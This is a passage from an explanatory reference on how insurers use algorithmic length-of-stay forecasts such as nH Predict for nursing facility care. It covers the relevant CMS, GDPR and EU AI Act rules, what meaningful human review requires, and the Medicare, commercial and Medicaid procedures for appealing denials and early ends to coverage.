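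CMS took a broad view of tools that support clinical decisions when it used the rule's definition in a proposal it later abandoned. In the Federal Register, it listed risk prediction and resource allocation among the uses of such tools because they affect the care people receive. An insurer might still object that paying for care is not a clinical decision. In a 2024 memo, CMS also reminded insurers of the discrimination law and advised them to check an algorithm for bias before using it.

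Even if the rule applies, it does not forbid using age, which can be a legitimate predictor of recovery. It also does not treat poverty as a protected characteristic, so a forecast that was too short for patients who could not afford a daily charge would break the rule only if it also disadvantaged a protected group in a way the law prohibits. A forecast that was equally wrong for everyone would not break the rule.

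### When producing a score is already a decision

Under European data protection law, the first consideration is how much the recipient of a score relies on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a company that only supplies a score can make such a decision.

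A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

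The judges wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. A bank employee's brief involvement could then take the case outside Article 22. The bank could not explain the score because it would not know how the agency had produced it, and the agency would owe no explanation under that article.

Suppose a European health insurer buys length-of-stay forecasts from a contractor, and its staff stop payment on the predicted day in 95% of cases. A patient could argue that the forecast was already the decision, even though an employee signed each notice. She would not have to show that the employee ignored her file. The insurer could reply that the forecasts were accurate and that staff had usually reached the same answer independently. A court would then want to know what happened when staff thought the forecast was wrong. The ruling sets no percentage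 for drawing "strongly" on a score. It also concerned credit, so applying it to care funding is still an argument by analogy.

The court's approach is close to this reference's definition of binding use, because both depend on what people do with a score. A target of staying within 1% of the forecast would be relevant evidence under the court's test, even if the written policy called the tool a guide.

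Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. A decision that uses health data also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A country could therefore pass a law like Australia's and argue that consistent funding is such an interest. The difficulty would be the safeguards, which the court in *SCHUFA* took to include at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result. It is doubtful that an official who could only check that the form was complete would provide either.

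The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care. For private health insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing. It could therefore cover a forecast used by a public care fund, but might not cover one that a private insurer uses to decide when to stop paying for a stay. A simple points formula written entirely by people may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

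Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

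### More than a signature

Human review adds something to an algorithm only if the reviewer can reach a different answer. The reviewer needs current records, enough time to read them, and the authority to approve more care. The reviewer also has to apply the coverage test, which for a nursing facility stay is whether the patient will still need daily skilled care on the day payment is due to end. A note such as "walked 50 metres unaided on Tuesday and no longer needs intravenous medicine" begins to answer that question and gives the treating therapist something to check, while "recovery consistent with the projected stay" does not answer it.

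EU data protection authorities come close to describing such a review in their guidance on Article 22. They reject involvement that is only a "token gesture" and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The AI Act adds that the reviewer should be aware of automation bias. Both sources protect the reviewer's freedom to disagree more strongly than the American rules do, but neither specifies what a patient must be able to do before nursing care can stop.

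The 2024 CMS memo comes nearest to specifying what the review must contain. Read with section 422.101, it identifies the criterion, the evidence, and when the patient must fail to meet the criterion. It does not allow the forecast to substitute for that assessment. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement would be a useful addition, but it does not bind Medicare Advantage plans. Neither rule covers the coordinator who prepares the file, so a manager could still judge her by how closely her patients' stays match the forecast.

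CMS could close much of the remaining gap by adding the reassessment to the regulation and requiring a short record of it. The record would include who reassessed the patient, when, from which records, and which finding showed that she no longer qualified. It could also include the forecast and whether the reviewer had seen it. Dr Adams could complete the record in a few minutes, since she concluded from the therapy notes that her patient could manage at home, but Dr Clark would have no finding to enter.

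## How can a patient challenge a denial or an early end to coverage?

A patient who thinks her plan has wrongly refused care or stopped paying too soon can have someone outside the plan review her records. Medicare has separate procedures for challenging a refused admission to a nursing facility, an end to payment during a stay there, and a hospital discharge. They differ in who decides, how long the patient has to act, and who pays while she waits, so a patient who starts the wrong procedure can miss the deadline for the one she needs.

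### A refused admission

When a hospital asks a Medicare Advantage plan to approve a nursing facility stay, the plan has 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days, which it can sometimes extend to 14, to answer an ordinary one, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers' Approval and Denial Practices*. If the plan refuses, it must send a written notice. The instructions for CMS's *Notice of Denial of Medical Coverage (or Payment)* require a specific explanation, the coverage rule or plan policy behind the refusal, and the information the plan would need to approve the care. The list of missing information may be the most useful part, because if the hospital left out something such as the therapist's notes, it can send them the same day.

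The patient or her doctor can then ask the plan to reconsider within 65 days of the date on the notice. An ordinary reconsideration can take 30 days, but the plan must make an expedited decision within 72 hours, so someone waiting in a hospital bed should ask for one at once. The plan must expedite the case if a doctor states that waiting could seriously harm the patient's health. When the dispute is about medical necessity, the plan must have a physician who took no part in the first denial reconsider it.

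If the plan still intends to refuse, or misses its deadline, it must forward the case to an independent review entity, an outside company that works for Medicare. The patient does not have to request this step. After that review, she has 60 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge if enough money is at stake. The threshold was $180 in 2022, according to the *MA appeal chart*, and it changes with inflation. The Medicare Appeals Council and then a federal court can review the judge's decision.

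The plan does not pay for nursing facility care while she appeals. She can stay in the hospital as long as it keeps her, go home, or enter the facility at her own expense and hope for repayment. If she needs rehabilitation this week, the later levels of appeal are mainly a way to recover money.

### An end to payment during a stay

A patient already in a nursing facility can appeal directly to a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent body that reviews cases for Medicare, without going through the plan first. Two companies, Acentra and Commence, serve as QIOs in different states. The procedure derives partly from *Grijalva v. Shalala*, a 1996 case in which a federal court ordered notices and fast hearings for members of private Medicare plans who were refused urgent care.

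In the earlier example, the software forecast 18 days for the 80-year-old woman with the repaired hip, and her care coordinator expected 25. Her plan might decide to stop paying on day 18, a Wednesday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, day 16 | The facility hands her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, with Wednesday as the last covered day |
| Tuesday, noon | Her deadline for contacting the QIO |
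| Tuesday, close of business | The plan's detailed explanation is due, if the QIO told the plan about the appeal that day |
| Wednesday, close of business | The QIO's decision is due, if it had the information it needed on Tuesday |
| Thursday, day 19 | The first day she may have to pay for herself |

*Fast appeals*, a page on Medicare.gov, gives the deadline as noon on the day before coverage ends, while the eCFR text for traditional Medicare gives it as noon on the day after the patient receives the notice. If the facility delivers the notice at 4 p.m. on Monday and coverage ends on Wednesday, both deadlines fall at noon on Tuesday, so the patient has 20 hours to appeal, most of them overnight.

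Appealing on time costs her nothing if the QIO keeps to this timetable, because she hears the result before the first uncovered day. The larger risk is staying after losing the appeal. Dolores Millam was billed almost $40,000 for roughly nine and a half weeks, or about $600 a day. At that rate, the week from day 19 to day 25 would cost the woman with the repaired hip $4,200. If she won and her plan charged the same copayments as traditional Medicare, she would pay $217 a day from day 21, or $1,085 for the week.

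CMS's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage* could mislead her because it tells patients that their services will continue during the appeal, which does not mean the plan will pay for them. If the QIO decides late and rules against her, she may owe for the days since Wednesday. The federal regulation on these appeals, section 422.626, makes two exceptions. The plan pays for the extra days if it caused the delay by sending its records late, and if the first notice was defective, coverage runs until at least two days after a valid one.

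If she loses, she has 60 days to ask the QIO to look again, and the QIO has up to 14 days to answer. If she asks on Thursday and stays in the facility, she could face $8,400 in charges before the second decision. If her coordinator was right about day 25, she would have stopped needing care a week before the answer came. Traditional Medicare is faster at this stage. A different contractor decides within 72 hours if the patient asks by noon on the day after the QIO's decision. In either programme, she can continue to a judge, the Appeals Council and a federal court, as with a refused admission. Frances Walter took this route and waited more than a year for her ruling.

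### What happens if she calls at two o'clock

A call on Tuesday afternoon would be late, but the QIO would still take the case. Until the end of 2024, a Medicare Advantage member who missed the deadline had to appeal to the plan that had just ended her coverage. She also lost the right to a fast appeal if she left the facility before her coverage ended, even if she left for fear of the bill. CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A Fast Appeals Notices* (2024) explains that both restrictions ended on 1 January 2025, which gave plan members the same rights as people in traditional Medicare.

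Some official advice is out of date, as *Fast appeals* and CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* still direct patients who call after the deadline to their plan. CMS removed this instruction from the current notice, which a patient can show to any staff member who repeats it.

A late appeal delays the decision, so the patient in the example could no longer count on having one by Wednesday evening, and she would have to pay for the days after that unless she won. CMS expected the change to move about 8,000 appeals a year from plans to QIOs. It based this estimate on anecdotal reports that 2.5% of fast appeals in traditional Medicare are late. The estimate leaves out patients who never called because they assumed that a missed deadline was final.

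### A hospital discharge

A hospital must give each Medicare inpatient an "Important Message from Medicare" within two days of admission, and usually another copy shortly before discharge. The patient can contact the QIO until the end of the planned discharge day.

Suppose that day is Thursday, and she calls in the morning. If the QIO notifies her Medicare Advantage plan the same day, she should receive a detailed notice by noon on Friday, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). The QIO decides within a day of receiving the information it asked for. If it rules against her on Saturday, she owes only her usual share of the costs for the extra time until noon on Sunday. If she wins, her coverage continues only if the plan authorised the admission or the admission was urgent or an emergency.

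A hospital patient who appeals on time therefore has stronger financial protection than a nursing facility patient, whose protection ends on the date in her notice even if no decision has arrived. A hospital patient who appeals late loses that protection, but in traditional Medicare the QIO will still review her case, and a plan member can ask her plan to review it. If the QIO rules against a plan member who has left the hospital, she can appeal to a judge, the Appeals Council and federal court, according to CMS guidance quoted in ICD10monitor's *Leveraging the QIO for Patient-Level Appeals Under MA Final Rule 4208*.

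An appeal against a hospital discharge does not settle whether the plan must pay for a nursing facility. If the plan refuses to cover the facility the day before the hospital plans to discharge the patient, she may need two appeals at once. The Quality Improvement Organization would consider whether she still needs hospital care, and the plan would reconsider whether she qualifies for the facility.

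### What the reviewer reads

In a nursing facility appeal, the QIO asks the patient why her coverage should continue and reviews her medical records and the plan's submission. It has to decide whether she still meets Medicare's coverage criteria, so the dispute is about her need for daily skilled care. Section 422.626 puts the burden on the plan to prove that ending coverage is correct, so the patient should win if neither side has much evidence.

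The QIO can disagree with the plan's physician about the same therapy notes, whereas an Australian internal reviewer presumably has to apply a fixed formula. But the QIO works from what the facility wrote down. If the nurses saw the woman with the repaired hip struggle every night but recorded only that she "tolerated therapy well", the reviewer may never learn that she struggled unless she or her daughter mentions it on the phone.

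### Can she find out whether a prediction was used?

The plan has no clear duty to tell the patient that it used prediction software. CMS's *Detailed Explanation of Non-coverage*, the form that a plan fills in after a patient appeals, has spaces for the facts behind the decision, the Medicare rules and any specific plan policy, but none for software. A plan that relied on a forecast as a fact should list it there, but UnitedHealth maintains that its physicians do not rely on nH Predict to deny care, so in its view there is nothing to list. A forecast that only led a coordinator to review the stay on day 16 would be even less likely to appear, because it is a reason for the date of the review, not for its result.

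The patient can also ask for copies of everything the plan sent to the QIO, which will include the forecast if the plan sent it. The plan has until close of business the next day to provide them. If she asks on Tuesday, the papers may arrive on Wednesday evening along with the decision, so they would help more with a second appeal than with the first.

Federal privacy law gives her a broader right to records that a health plan uses to make decisions about its members, including case management records. That right probably covers a stored nH Predict report, whether or not a physician relied on it. But the plan has 30 days to respond, and her stay may be over by then. The facility may be the quickest source, because naviHealth says it routinely shares the tool's findings with doctors and patients. On the day she arrives, she or her family could ask the therapist whether the plan has mentioned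 an expected discharge date.

### Answering a predicted length of stay

A patient has to counter the plan's claim that she no longer qualifies for coverage. She does not have to show that the algorithm's forecast was wrong, and evidence about the care she needs this week is more effective than criticism of the algorithm.

A doctor's note should identify the service the patient needs, how often she needs it, why it takes a nurse or therapist to provide it, and why she cannot practically get it at home. The reviewer can check these details against the chart, but a note that she "would benefit from more rehabilitation" gives the reviewer little to check. For the woman with the repaired hip, the note might read: "Needs a physical therapist five days a week to retrain walking with a frame. Lost her balance twice on Monday and needed the therapist to correct her. Lives alone, with 12 steps to the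 door."

| What the plan may argue | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Similar patients have gone home by now | This week's therapy and nursing notes, showing a task that still takes professional skill |
| She has stopped improving | The therapist's reasons why keeping her present ability, or slowing its loss, takes skilled treatment |
| She could have therapy at home | How often she needs treatment, what local agencies can provide, and who would be with her between visits |
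| She only needs help with washing and dressing | A doctor's account of how her conditions interact and what a nurse has to watch for |

A patient who is denied coverage for having stopped improving, or "plateaued", can cite the settlement in *Jimmo v. Sebelius*. Glenda Jimmo, other patients and advocacy groups sued in 2011, alleging that Medicare's contractors routinely refused to cover skilled care for people who were unlikely to get better. Under the settlement, which a federal court approved in 2013, CMS revised its manuals to clarify that coverage depends on the need for skilled care, not the potential for improvement. The judge later found that CMS had explained this poorly, and in 2017 she ordered the agency to publish a statement disavowing any "improvement standard". The principle also applies to Medicare Advantage.

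It matters for length-of-stay tools because nH Predict estimates, among other things, how much function a patient is likely to gain. A manager who expects a patient to leave once those gains level off is close to applying the standard that CMS disavowed. Suppose the woman with the repaired hip also has Parkinson's disease and has walked the same 20 metres every day for a week. She can still qualify if a therapist has to adjust her exercises as her stiffness changes, to keep her from losing the ability to walk. She probably does not qualify if she only needs to repeat a fixed set of exercises with an aide beside her.

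The *Jimmo* settlement left Medicare's other conditions in place, including the need for daily skilled care and the 100-day limit. It does little for a patient whose family feels she needs more time unless her therapist can describe the skilled care involved.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

CMS estimates that facilities and home health agencies delivered about 21 million notices ending coverage in 2023. Patients filed 369,755 fast appeals, fewer than two for every 100 notices. Patients receive the notice whenever covered care ends, even if they want to go home, so most probably had nothing to contest. These figures include home health care, so they do not give an appeal rate for nursing facilities.

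Medicare Advantage members filed 322,379 of the appeals and people in traditional Medicare filed 47,376, although traditional Medicare had slightly more people. That is about ten appeals per 1,000 plan members and 1.4 per 1,000 people in traditional Medicare. A higher rate among plan members would be expected if plans ended stays sooner, which they have a reason to do, but an appeal shows only that a patient objected.

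Acentra, a contractor that reviews patients' appeals and has no stake in the cost of their care, reported in a webinar that Medicare Advantage members filed 93% of the nursing facility appeals it received. It said it sided with the patient in 48% of those cases, finding that they still needed skilled care when their plan decided to end the stay. These figures cover one contractor, are reported second-hand in the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026), and do not show whether software influenced any of the decisions.

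Patients won a smaller share of appeals at the facility studied in *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now*. Between March 2024 and March 2025, 47 of its 453 short-term patients appealed, and 11 of the 47 (23%) won. Twenty of those who appealed were in traditional Medicare, which may partly explain the lower success rate. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. Half of the first appeals came within 19 days of admission.

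In the same study, patients who won left a median of eight days after first appealing, compared with four days for those who lost. On the timetable above, four days after a Tuesday appeal is Saturday, so a typical patient who lost may have owed for two or three days, or about $1,200 to $1,800 at Millam's rate. The study's abstract does not report what patients paid.

Hospital patients rarely win discharge appeals. RACmonitor's *Appeal by Midnight, or Else* reports that one of the two QIO companies received more than 5,000 of these appeals in 2019 and ruled for the hospital in about 89% of them. A hospital's own doctors decide that a patient can leave, but a nursing facility patient's plan may stop paying while the staff treating her still think she should stay. This could explain much of the gap in success rates between the two settings, because a reviewer will often find notes in the nursing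 facility chart that support the patient.

None of these figures covers people who wanted to appeal and could not. Nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center helpline last year were about denials, and many callers struggled to understand what the plan had sent them. Facility staff must deliver the notice by hand, or read it by phone to an absent representative and send a copy, so that patients can ask questions, but this helps only if the person hearing it is well enough to ask. A patient recovering from brain surgery, as Gary Bent was, needs a relative who can call to appeal by noon the next day.

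### Winning, and then another notice

A successful appeal restores coverage, but the plan can end coverage again as soon as it decides the patient no longer qualifies. Frank Perry received a new notice that his coverage would end two days after he won his appeal. LeadingAge's *New Year New NOMNC and DENC Forms* reports that some nursing home residents have had to appeal as many as nine times, because plans issued new notices within a day or two of losing an appeal. The association, whose members gain from longer stays, does not say how common such cases are.

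Even a patient with a strong case can lose coverage if the plan keeps issuing notices, because the plan can stop paying after she loses a single appeal. If a QIO correctly restored coverage 90% of the time, a patient who still qualified throughout would have only a 39% chance of winning nine appeals in a row (0.9⁹). She would also have to meet nine separate deadlines.

Since 2025, a plan that loses an appeal and tries again to end coverage has had to state, in its detailed explanation, what specific change in the patient's condition since the last appeal justifies ending it. Plans had until 1 April 2025 to adopt the new form. For example, if the QIO ruled on Wednesday that a woman needed daily therapy to walk safely, a notice on Friday should cite a change since then, such as a therapist's record that she had walked and climbed stairs alone on Thursday.

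Requiring a plan to explain what has changed since it lost an appeal is an improvement, because it prevents the plan from simply repeating the argument it lost. But the plan gives this explanation only after the patient appeals again, so a patient who is too tired to make another call never learns whether anything changed. CMS could fix this by requiring the plan to identify the change in the first notice, before it ends coverage a second time.

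### Commercial insurance and Medicaid

Most members of commercial plans appeal to the plan first. If the plan upholds a denial that involved medical judgement, they have four months to request external review by an independent organisation, whose decision binds the plan. An ordinary external review can take up to 45 days and an urgent one up to 72 hours. In urgent cases, a patient can request the internal appeal and the external review at the same time. When a plan cuts short a course of treatment it has approved, it must generally keep covering that treatment until it decides the internal appeal.

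These patients may also have a stronger right to see a prediction. Federal rules entitle them to evidence that the plan considered, relied on or "generated" in connection with their claim. If a coordinator ran a length-of-stay forecast as part of the review, the plan would have generated it, even if the physician ignored it. A Medicare Advantage member in a fast appeal gets the file the plan chose to send to the QIO, but has no such clear right to see a prediction.

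Medicaid gives the strongest protection against going without care during a dispute. eCFR's *Maintaining services* applies when a state agency gives advance notice, usually ten days, that it will reduce or end services. If the patient asks for a fair hearing before the change takes effect, the agency generally has to continue the services until the hearing decision, though the state may try to recover the cost if the patient loses. People in private Medicaid plans usually have to appeal to the plan first, and they can keep their services only if the period the plan originally authorised has not run out. A patient whose plan approves care for two weeks at a time can therefore have little approved care left to continue during an appeal.

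Under Medicaid's rule, the woman with the repaired hip would have had ten days to find a lawyer and collect her records while her care continued, whereas Medicare gives her until noon on Tuesday. The longer period costs the programme money because it also pays for patients who no longer qualify but appeal anyway.

### One patient at a time

A QIO decides whether to restore a patient's coverage by comparing her condition with the coverage criteria, so it does not have to work out why the plan ended coverage on that date. If the QIO restores coverage, the plan pays for the days it should have paid for. The decision does not bind the plan in other patients' cases.

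Suppose a plan stopped paying for 1,000 patients' care on the dates an algorithm had forecast. Of these patients, 100 appealed and 48 won. Each of the 48 would receive a decision about her own balance, wounds or medicines. If the plan never sent the forecasts to the QIO, reviewers could not tell that all 1,000 dates came from the same algorithm. The plan could truthfully describe the 48 as close cases on which physicians disagreed. The 900 patients who never appealed would receive no decision.

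The cases are hard to connect using official records. CMS does not collect the notices, which stay with the facilities and plans, and it does not intend to publish data about them. Before 2025, it did not count the late appeals that plans handled themselves.

Nursing homes can notice a pattern more easily than any patient or reviewer, because they deliver every notice and the plan often tells them the expected discharge date. A facility could record the forecast, the date coverage ended and the result of any appeal for each resident. An outsider could then check those records against the plan's without relying on either side's account of what the physicians were thinking.
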